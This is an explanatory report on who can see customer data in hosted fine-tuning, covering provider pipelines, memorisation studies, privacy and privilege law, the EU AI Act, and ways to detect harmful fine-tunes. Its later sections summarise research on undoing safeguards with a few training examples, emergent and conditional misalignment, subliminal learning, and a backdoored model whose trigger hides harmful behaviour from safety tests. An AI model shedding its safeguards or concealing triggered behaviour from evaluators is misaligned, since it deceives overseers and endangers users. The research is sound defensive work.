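# Customer data confidentiality and provider inspection in hosted fine-tuning

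## Who can see a customer's data when a provider fine-tunes a model?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller set of examples so that it does one job better or writes in a particular style. In hosted fine-tuning, a customer sends its examples to the provider that runs the model, which trains a private version and keeps it on its own machines or a cloud company's. Many customers don't want anyone at these companies to read or keep their examples, which may be patient records, contracts or source code. The provider wants to inspect customer data because fine-tuning can remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and because misuse may become visible only over weeks of use.

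A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Inference means using the trained weights to turn a new input (the prompt) into an output. Microsoft's *AI on Azure 101*, an introduction for software developers, explains that fine-tuning changes the weights again. The customer may deal with two companies. The model developer made the base model, as OpenAI made GPT-4.1. The cloud host owns the machines that run the model, and may be Microsoft, through its Foundry service, or Amazon, through Bedrock. Sometimes one company is both, and "provider" means either one when the difference does not matter.

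Customers who fine-tune a closed model have to send their data to wherever the model runs, because the developer keeps the weights secret and training needs each example and the weights in the same memory. For each example, the training program runs the input through the model, compares the prediction with the output the customer wanted, and computes how much to change each adjustable weight to reduce the error.

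A customer that accepts an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, can tune it locally and avoid giving a provider access to its data. *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model* describes tuning a local copy of Meta's Llama 3 on 560 cases from University Hospital Erlangen in Germany. In a Japanese study, *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, Google's open Gemma 2 27B, tuned on only 500 clinical notes, scored 0.906 at extracting infection and vaccination data from free text. The commercial Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.875 without tuning, and the difference was not statistically significant. Local tuning may therefore sacrifice little performance on narrow extraction work, though this may not hold for longer writing.

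Hosted fine-tuning also lags well behind the strongest models. The newest OpenAI model listed in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* is GPT-5, which is only in private preview. OpenAI is closing its own self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and its last active customers lose the ability to start jobs on January 6, 2027. Microsoft, by contrast, has extended training on two older models for current customers. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, by a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026), reports that hundreds of customers use tuned versions of them.

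### Twenty thousand discharge letters

A hypothetical hospital group wants to fine-tune a model rented from Microsoft to draft discharge letters, the summaries sent to a patient's own doctor after a hospital stay. It has 20,000 old letters and pairs each with the clinical notes behind it, using the notes as the input and the letter as the desired output.

The hospital first writes its pairs into a text file, one example per line, and uploads it, which puts a complete second copy of the letters outside the hospital. Microsoft encrypts the file, stores it in the customer's own section of the cloud, and lets the customer delete it at any time. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, leaves the file in a storage bucket that the customer controls, and the training job fetches it from there, according to AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*. In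 both cases, the cloud host owns the disks. The hospital's administrators can read the file, and technically so could any engineer at the host with access to both the storage and the encryption keys. Microsoft promises that other customers and OpenAI cannot read the file.

Before training starts, software scans every letter. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automated check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the content exceeds a set severity, the job fails and the hospital gets a message naming the categories. No employee needs to open the file, and Microsoft stores no training data for the check. Mistakes seem likely, though, since letters from a psychiatric ward routinely mention self-harm. One OpenAI customer complained in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked* that OpenAI had refused a file as unsafe even though its own moderation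 model flagged none of the entries. Such a complaint is hard to settle unless somebody reads the file.

During training, the letters stay decrypted in the memory of the host's machines for minutes or hours while the program makes several full passes, called epochs, over the file. An engineer with enough control of those machines could read the letters there, regardless of the contract's terms. Confidential computing, which processes data in hardware-protected memory, is meant to prevent this. If the hospital picks Microsoft's cheaper "Global" training option, Microsoft also copies the hospital's data and weights to whichever region does the training.

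Fine-tuning usually produces something much smaller than a new copy of the model. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B (4,096 × r) and A (r × 4,096), and the tuned model uses W + BA in place of W. At r = 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Full fine-tuning would change every entry of W and produce a complete private set of weights. Microsoft's service also saves a checkpoint, a working version of the tuned model, at the end of each epoch, and the last three remain available when the job ends.

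Microsoft then tests the tuned model before the hospital can use it. Software simulates conversations with the model and scores its answers for the same categories of harm. The answers are held temporarily on Microsoft's machines, but the service logs only whether the model is deployable. OpenAI also runs safety tests, and the results can vary. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated a run with the same data and settings, and the new model failed where the earlier one had passed.

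Once the host deploys the tuned model, the hospital's software starts sending it requests. Microsoft promises that only the hospital may call the model, but the host keeps the weights. On Bedrock, for example, the training file sits in the customer's bucket, but the tuned model goes into one that AWS controls. Microsoft deletes a deployment after 15 idle days but keeps the model until the hospital deletes it.

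The last stage is the logging of use. Every prompt now contains a current patient's notes, and every output is a draft letter. A real-time classifier scores both automatically and need not store anything. Abuse monitoring also looks for use that breaks the provider's rules. Some of it is cross-request monitoring, which looks for misuse spread over a series of requests and so requires the provider to keep some information between them. When Microsoft's system finds signs of abuse, it may select a sample of prompts and outputs for review. Other AI models do most of the reviewing, with human review by authorised employees where necessary. Those employees fetch individual requests by number, from secured workstations, with temporary permission from a manager. Despite these strict controls, a Microsoft employee can still end up reading a patient's notes under the default terms.

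### Five promises that sound alike

When the hospital's lawyer asks whether anyone will see the letters, a salesperson may well reply that the provider never trains on customer data. But a provider can keep that promise and still let someone read the letters. Providers in this market make at least five different promises about customer data.

| Promise | What it rules out | What it still allows |
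|---|---|---|
| No training of shared models | Using the letters to improve a model that other customers use | Storing the letters, and letting staff read them |
| No access for the model developer | OpenAI reading letters that the hospital sent to Microsoft | Microsoft reading them |
| No human review | Employees reading flagged prompts and outputs | Automated checks, and storage of the training file |
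| No storage, or zero data retention (ZDR) | Keeping prompts and outputs after processing, with stated exceptions | Reading by software in passing, and keeping uploaded files and tuned weights |
| Customer-managed key | Reading stored data once the hospital withdraws its encryption key | Reading while the key is in use, as it must be during training |

Microsoft's default terms are consistent with the promises about shared models and the developer, but not with the one about human review. The hospital can apply for an exemption called modified abuse monitoring, which ends human review and the storage that goes with it. The exemption covers prompts and outputs, not training data, so the 20,000 letters would stay in Microsoft's cloud until the hospital deleted them.

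Amazon relies partly on architecture to keep the model's developer from seeing customer data. AWS's *Data protection* describes accounts that the Bedrock team owns and that the developer cannot enter. AWS copies the developer's software into these accounts, so prompts, outputs and logs never reach the developer. This is stronger than a promise not to look, but it protects the hospital only from the developer, and the hospital needs another promise to protect it from Amazon itself.

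### Why training data is more exposed than a prompt

In ordinary use, the model processes one patient's notes in seconds, and a provider that promises zero retention can delete them immediately. For a training job, the provider has to store the file while the job is queued and through every epoch, and the hospital will probably want it kept for the next round of tuning. Anyone who opens that file can also see 20,000 sorted and cleaned cases, each with the answer a doctor approved, rather than the one patient in a single logged request.

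The tuned weights may then retain some of the text of the letters. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System with the identifying details left in. They gave the models part of a training record and counted how often the output contained 30 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) copied from the original. For the general-purpose version, tuning raised the rate from zero to 2.3% with a 50-token prompt, and from 7% to 28% with a 500-token prompt. Across 10,000 outputs, this tuned model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The total doesn't measure how many patients were exposed, since an age alone identifies nobody and some of the names may be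 doctors'.

In the medical version of the model, memorisation had already risen by the third or fourth epoch, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Training for too long therefore does not explain the result, and the hospital could not have avoided the memorisation by stopping early without giving up some accuracy.

The experiment closest to the hospital's case found much less. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on 26,306 German discharge summaries. The models learned to write follow-up plans, and personal names appeared only in the inputs. The researchers supplied the 50 tokens before a name and took the model's most likely continuation. A small Llama got one name right with or without tuning. When the prompt also included the name's first letter, tuning raised the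 number of correct answers from 25 to 91, but they covered 15 distinct names both before and after. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the number of correct answers fell from 83 to 48. The invented hospital is at greater risk in one respect, because its model is trained to produce the letters themselves, including any names left in them.

How much patient data an attacker can extract from a trained model depends a good deal on what the attacker already knows. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 378,035 notes from family practices. They used continued pretraining, in which a model learns to predict whole documents, so their figures do not apply directly to fine-tuning. An attacker with only public facts such as age and occupation got almost nothing. One who knew the patient's name, birth date and latest appointment,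 as a billing clerk or a relative might, got verbatim training text in 95.9% of outputs, although 36% of the matching tokens were template wording. The outputs could also be used to distinguish patients with an abortion on record from similar patients without one, with a score of 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) offers some reassurance, as it found that models tuned with LoRA, the method Microsoft uses, were highly resistant to extraction. But its setup resembles earlier attacks that start from an almost blank prompt, and a relative with an appointment slip would start with much more information.

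The risk varies widely, and the hospital cannot easily tell in advance which letters its adapter will memorize. It is prudent to treat the tuned weights and every checkpoint as customer data, since anyone who can copy or freely query them has some chance of recovering a letter. The same caution applies to the provider's own safety test, because the tuned model's answers could include a patient's name.

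### The same material

A provider that never inspects fine-tuning jobs risks letting a customer remove a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that ten training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, were enough to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. To catch a job like that, the provider can examine the training file, the tuned model's answers, and the requests people later send it. For the hospital, those are its 20,000 letters, text that may repeat them, and the notes of the patients now on its wards. The customer wants this material kept unread, but the provider cannot tell a file of discharge letters from a file of malware requests unless a person or a program reads it.

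## What does the law say about keeping the data private and about inspecting it?

Most privacy laws let a provider store a customer's data, and let its employees read some of it, as long as a suitable contract is in place. Customers often describe their duties as stricter than this. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI argued that retention requirements conflict with many organisations' "security obligations or commitments to the people they serve". Some of those obligations come from statutes, but the commitments are usually promises that organisations chose to make to their clients.

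| Kind of data | May the provider store it? | May the provider's staff read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data in the EU | Yes, under a contract, for as long as the purpose requires | Yes, on the customer's instructions and under a duty of confidentiality |
| US patient data | Yes, under a business associate agreement | Yes, for the purposes in the agreement |
| Professional secrets, under German law | Yes, if the service requires it | Only as far as the service requires it |
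| Privileged legal material | Yes, but loose terms may cost the client the privilege | Same risk |
| Trade secrets | Yes, under a confidentiality agreement | Yes, under the same agreement |
| Export-controlled technical data | Yes, with limits on place and access | Only people whom the export rules allow |
| Classified data | Only on accredited systems | Only cleared people who need to know |

### Where a contract is enough, and where it isn't

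If the hospital with the 20,000 discharge letters is in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats it as the controller of its patients' data, meaning the party that decides why and how to use them. The provider is its processor. Article 5 allows the hospital to keep data that identify patients only as long as its purpose requires. This principle, called storage limitation, sets no fixed number of days, so a 30-day log is lawful if there is a good reason to keep it that long. Under Article 28, the processor may act only on the hospital's documented instructions, and it must delete or return the data when the service ends unless a law requires it to keep them. It must also ensure that everyone it authorises to process the data is under a duty of confidentiality, a rule which assumes that some of its employees may see the data.

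The customer's best GDPR argument is that a provider that reads flagged prompts to protect its own service, rather than on the hospital's instructions, has chosen the purpose itself. If so, Article 28 makes the provider a controller for that reading, and it needs its own legal ground. For ordinary personal data, a "legitimate interest" may be enough. Health data also need a ground from the closed list in Article 9, which doesn't include legitimate interest. The two sides can try to solve this by writing abuse monitoring into the hospital's instructions, but a careful data protection officer still has good reason to ask for an exemption. The same argument applies to automated scans, which are also processing. A hospital can defend accepting a classifier while rejecting human review on the ground that the classifier is less intrusive, but the GDPR doesn't exempt the classifier.

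Storage limitation may also apply to the tuned weights. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. The memorisation results vary so much that the hospital would have to test its own adapter to know whether it meets that standard.

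The American equivalent for patient data is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The hospital must sign a business associate agreement with any company that handles identifiable patient data on its behalf. The provider may then use the data only as the agreement permits or the law requires. It must secure the data, report breaches, and return or destroy the data when the agreement ends, if feasible. Its staff may read records, but usually only the minimum their task requires. For example, OpenAI customers who have signed its healthcare addendum may send patient data to eligible services even in Safety Retention, a mode in which OpenAI employees may read content that its classifiers have flagged. Fine-tuning is not available in that mode.

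Professional secrecy can be stricter, since the duty falls on the doctor or lawyer personally and breaking it may be a crime. Under section 203 of Germany's criminal code, they can face up to a year in prison for disclosing a client's secret without authority. Since 2017 it has allowed them to share secrets with outside companies, including IT providers, as far as the service requires and if they bind those companies to secrecy. A German hospital could probably let an engineer see letters to repair a failed training job. Letting a reviewer read them for signs of abuse is harder to justify, because the hospital doesn't need the review to get its letters drafted. The provider could reply that it won't offer the service without review.

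Trade secret law does not prohibit a company from sharing its secrets with a provider. In the US and the EU, however, the company can sue over a stolen secret only if it took reasonable steps to protect it. A confidentiality agreement with the provider normally counts as a reasonable step. Letting the provider keep source code forever, with no limits on access, would weaken the company's case.

A contract helps least with military and classified data. Under US export rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign national counts as an export, even within the United States. The rules exempt end-to-end encrypted data only while no one but the sender and the intended recipient can decrypt it, and training requires the examples to be decrypted in the host's memory. A customer with drawings of missile parts must therefore keep foreign nationals from accessing that memory or get an export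 licence. The claim that the law forbids inspection is correct for classified data on an ordinary commercial cloud, but the law also forbids uploading the data there.

For most other customers, the strictest limits are in their own contracts. A law firm may have promised a bank that no supplier will retain the bank's documents. In 2026, Anthropic began keeping traffic to its strongest models for 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), this overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Although no statute had changed, a firm that had made such a promise could no longer use those models for the bank's work without breaking it.

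### When a court orders the provider to keep everything

Customers also have a reason to avoid storage that has nothing to do with the provider's staff. A provider's promise to delete data does not bind a court. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other news publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as possible evidence. OpenAI normally removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. (An API is the interface through which a customer's software calls the model.)

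In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI explained that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without a ZDR agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers using ZDR. OpenAI had no stored prompts or outputs to preserve for the ZDR customers. It did store Enterprise conversations, but the court clarified at a hearing on May 27 that the order excluded them. A judge in another case could decide to include such conversations, but could not order a company to preserve data it never stored.

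OpenAI asked the court to reconsider, but the judge refused, finding it too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. The two sides eventually negotiated an end to the general duty to preserve new logs, which stopped on September 26, 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to web domains the publishers had listed. OpenAI may therefore have kept an American API customer's prompts from that summer in its locked store long after the 30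 days had passed, if the customer didn't have ZDR.

A company may later have to give the evidence it preserves to the opposing party. In January 2026, a judge in the same litigation upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The judge reasoned that users had no substantial privacy interest in conversations they had voluntarily disclosed and that OpenAI "retains in the normal course of its business". Under that reasoning, it matters whether a provider stores the material at all.

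The preservation order concerned output logs, so it would have covered a tuned model's drafts but apparently not an uploaded training file. However, the hospital cannot rely on having no data to preserve, as ZDR customers could, because training requires a stored file. A publisher that suspected a customer had tuned a model on its books could ask a court to order the preservation of the training file, the checkpoints and the adapter.

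### Does an upload destroy legal privilege?

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of evidence, but sharing them with an outsider can forfeit the privilege. A law firm that wants to fine-tune a model on old client memos needs to know whether the provider counts as an outsider. American courts began ruling on AI services and confidentiality in 2025 and 2026, though none of the decisions discussed here concerned fine-tuning.

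In the best-known ruling, *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that privilege did not protect a user's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with securities fraud, had used Claude to write reports on his possible defence, and the FBI seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner had not used it at a lawyer's direction. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because the privacy policy Heppner had accepted allowed Anthropic to train on users' inputs and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff added that Heppner had waived privilege over any information from his lawyers that he had typed in.

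The last point rested partly on that privacy policy, whereas business contracts usually bar the provider from training shared models on customer data and limit disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* argues that enterprise services would satisfy the confidentiality requirement, though a non-lawyer's chats on them could still fail the other two. The law firm's old memos between lawyer and client already meet those two, so whether they stay privileged probably depends on the provider's terms.

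Dominguez Braswell (2026), the judge in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, was more willing to recognize privacy in AI use. Archie Morgan, who was suing a former employer without a lawyer, had used an AI tool to prepare the case. The dispute was about work product, a separate protection for material that a party prepares for litigation. A party usually loses this protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making that much more likely. The judge held that using an AI service does not automatically do either, and compared it to Gmail, whose users don't give up all privacy just because Google stores their messages.

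The same order set conditions for uploading the employer's confidential documents to an AI service. The provider's contract must bar it from storing or using the inputs to train or improve its model, and from disclosing them to third parties unless delivery of the service depends on it. The contract must also give the user a way to have the material deleted on request. Morgan had proposed excluding any service whose terms permitted internal human review. The judge found Morgan's wording too weak in other respects. Although the court was worried about AI services and confidential evidence, the final clause does not ban the provider's own staff from reading the material, a protection that many customers ask for.

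Fine-tuning fits that clause awkwardly because its purpose is to train a model on the inputs. A lawyer could argue that a private adapter is the customer's model and not the provider's, but a court might not agree. Deletion is also a problem, because erasing the training file doesn't remove what the adapter has memorised.

Other courts have been stricter. A federal court in Minnesota barred confidential data from generative AI platforms altogether in *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council* (2025), a rule that the law firm Fredrikson criticises for ignoring the difference between consumer and enterprise services. On December 2, 2026, a magistrate judge in Kansas found that a defendant, Alan Tillman, had broken a protective order by giving OpenAI's Codex program access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports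 that Tillman argued the files had never left his own drive. The judge held that giving the program access amounted to submitting the files to it. The order had required Tillman to certify in writing, beforehand, that he could delete the data from the AI tool, but he admitted that he could not vouch for the provider's retention and backup systems. Most customers of a hosted service also have to rely on what the provider tells them about those systems.

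### The duty to report child abuse images

Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, an online provider that gains actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearinghouse that passes reports to the police. This duty applies even if a customer has negotiated every available exemption. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence.

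The section expressly does not require providers to monitor customers or search for such material. One reason is that if Congress ordered providers to search, courts might treat them as agents of the government, whose searches generally need a warrant under the Constitution.

OpenAI has chosen to scan images and files as customers submit them to its main model services. It keeps any image that its classifier flags so that an employee can check it, even for ZDR customers. OpenAI attributes this exception to the reporting law, but the exception also depends on its own decision to scan. Because the classifier can be wrong, a person has to look at the image before the company can be confident that it has something to report. After a report, the law requires the provider to preserve the reported content for a year, which it cannot do if it has already deleted the image.

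Human review by the provider also affects whether the police need a warrant to open a customer's files. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that an investigator had needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed.

The exception applies only to images, so the hospital's text-only letters would not trigger it, although a children's clinic sending medical photographs could set off a false alarm. It also doesn't cover other crimes. No general American statute requires a provider to report a customer who asks a tuned model for malware, and OpenAI's terms leave exempt customers responsible for any moderation and reporting that the law requires of them.

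### Who answers for a tuned model in the EU?

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess risks from how people use them. The Act calls these general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model is one if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

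The *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025), published in July, explain who carries these duties after a model is fine-tuned. A customer becomes the legal provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the customer cannot find out or estimate the original model's figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

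The hospital's fine-tuning is far below both thresholds. Training compute is commonly estimated as 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. If the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, each pair of notes and letter runs to 3,000 tokens, and training makes three passes over the 20,000 pairs, then training covers 180 million tokens and takes roughly 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about 1/30,000 of the higher threshold. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present.

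The compute threshold is a poor way to spot a dangerous fine-tune. Compute is a reasonable guide to how much a model has learned, but removing a model's safeguards takes almost no compute, as the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. The Commission argues that above the threshold, the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification changes systemic risk. The developer may not foresee it far below the threshold either, unless it examines the data or the tuned model. The guidelines allow some flexibility, because the threshold is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the risk has changed significantly.

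For hosted fine-tuning, a footnote in the guidelines matters more than the threshold. Under the footnote, whether the original developer or the customer has "modified" the model depends on the case, and an important factor may be who controls the weights, "for example, in case of fine-tuning via API". The provider keeps the weights in hosted fine-tuning, so the Commission could decide that OpenAI, not the hospital, modified the model. That would give OpenAI a legal reason to inspect the job. The footnote doesn't settle what happens when the developer and the cloud host are different companies, as with OpenAI's models on Microsoft's machines.

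A customer that crossed the threshold would have duties only for its modification, but these would include preparing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the content used for training. If the original model carried systemic risk, the customer would also have to notify the Commission, assess risks and report incidents.

### Monitoring after release

Developers can show that they meet the Act's duties by following a voluntary code. Signatories commit to post-market monitoring, which means collecting information about a model's risks after release, as part of their risk analysis, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter, suggest methods such as user feedback, bug bounties, watching public forums, and privacy-preserving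 logging of inputs and outputs. Because a developer can choose among these, it could exempt some customers from logging and still claim to monitor the model by other means, although it would learn less about what those customers do.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. The European Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed the code and that its AI Office has been discussing compliance with them since 2025. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content.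 This ban has applied since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, and it gives providers another reason to test tuned image models.

Many fine-tuning customers will notice little of this yet. For models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply. These models include GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which customers can still fine-tune at Microsoft.

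California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, so it doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning customers. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law doesn't require them to log or review what customers do. But if a large developer's framework promised to monitor all use of a model, quietly exempting some customers could violate the law.

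The AI Act, the Commission's guidelines, the code and SB 53 do not specifically address customers whom a provider has exempted from monitoring. California's incident rules depend on the developer discovering an incident, just as the American duty to report abuse images depends on the provider knowing about them. A developer that keeps no records of a customer's use will discover fewer incidents in that use, and SB 53 does not require it to look for them in other ways. The AI Act's duty to assess risks from use is broader, and the Commission could decide that an assessment is incomplete if a large group of customers is unmonitored.

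## What does a provider need to see to recognise a harmful fine-tune?

The law mostly lets providers decide how to look for dangerous fine-tunes. Inspecting the training data, the tuned model or its later use involves different customer material in each case, so a confidentiality promise may rule out one kind of inspection and still allow the others.

| Where to look | Access needed | What it can catch | What it misses |
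|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The uploaded file | Openly harmful examples, before training starts | Harm that no single example reveals |
| Tuned model | Permission to send test prompts or examine the weights | Lost safeguards, whatever the cause | Behaviour that the tests don't bring out |
| Use after deployment | Live prompts and outputs, sometimes stored ones | Actual misuse, including behaviour that the tests missed | Misuse that looks ordinary, and harm done before an alarm |

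### Reading the training data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tested the model on 330 requests that OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Before tuning, 1.8% of the answers got the worst grade. That share rose to 88.8% after training on ten openly harmful examples, and to 91.8% after training on 100.

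In 2023, OpenAI's check on training files let all 100 harmful examples through, and its public moderation tool flagged only 21 of the answers. But when Qi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade the same examples, it gave every one the worst score. So even then, a capable model could recognise a crude file without any human reading it.

The same study found that harmless data can weaken safeguards too. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised its rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly, a similar set, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. A reviewer would find little to object to in either dataset. Fine-tuning on discharge letters could weaken the hospital's model in the same way, though this would matter less if only its letter-drafting software could use the model.

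Researchers have also shown that deliberately harmful tuning can pass checks of individual examples. *DataShield* (2026) describes a newer method that uses the model's internal state, not just the text, to estimate how far each example would push the model towards complying with harmful requests. This may catch harmful examples that look harmless to a human reader, but a program still has to process the customer's file.

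### When the examples don't reveal the effect

Some training data changes a model in ways that are hard to guess from its content. Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, the tuned model gave malicious answers, such as praise for Nazis or dangerous medical advice. The figure of 6,000 comes from a later OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025).

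It did so 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). The lower figure is probably the fairer estimate.

A competent programmer could spot the flaws in the code, but would have had little reason to expect that training on it would cause broader misalignment. Bad advice is harder to spot because the reviewer has to know the subject. Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment with wrong answers about health, law and car maintenance, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones. When they mixed good and bad data, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. If a hospital's doctors approved its letters, the share of bad ones should be well below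 25%.

Not all models show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently, and both have more than 200 billion weights. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code made GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models less aligned, and both Qwen models were also above that size. The low count among open models is therefore only limited reassurance for a provider that lets customers tune large ones. The effect can also be much stronger than in the original experiment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models that had been tuned on medical, financial and sports material to show the effect, and they gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 27% to 35% of the time.

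Stopping training earlier can often avoid misalignment. In five of the seven open-model training runs that produced misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. A provider could look for such a checkpoint by testing the ones it already saves, without opening the training file.

Subliminal learning leaves even less for a reviewer to find. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports this figure and notes that teachers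 also passed on broad misalignment through numbers.

Gisler and colleagues extended the result to ordinary prose. They had a copy of GPT-4.1 nano with a preference for dolphins paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training another copy on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19 points. Training on paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins raised it almost as much. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried.

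*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to worry less. In the open models studied, subliminal learning disappeared with full fine-tuning and usually faded when the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) differed between training and testing. One student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 13.0% with no system prompt. But Microsoft uses LoRA, and a business may well use the same system prompt in training and deployment.

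Subliminal learning seems to need a teacher and student that share a base model, which makes it an awkward way to attack a hosted service. Letters written by doctors don't carry this risk, but if the hospital had used GPT-4.1 to write its example letters and then tuned GPT-4.1 on them, the provider could not rule out an inherited trait by reading the letters.

### Testing the tuned model

A provider can test a tuned model by running its own prompts, without opening the training file. Microsoft's simulated conversations, one of its two automated checks, work this way. Such a test would catch both the crude ten-example attack and the accidental damage from training on Alpaca, because it measures how the tuned model behaves.

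Testing a fine-tuned model can miss harmful behaviour if the provider doesn't use the right prompts. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave the most harmful kind of answer to only 4.2% of their standard prompts. When the prompts contained a trigger they had trained it to recognise, the rate was 63.3%. To a provider that didn't know the trigger, the model would have looked almost as safe as the original.

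Models can develop this kind of condition without anyone intending it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the researchers asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer like Python code, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

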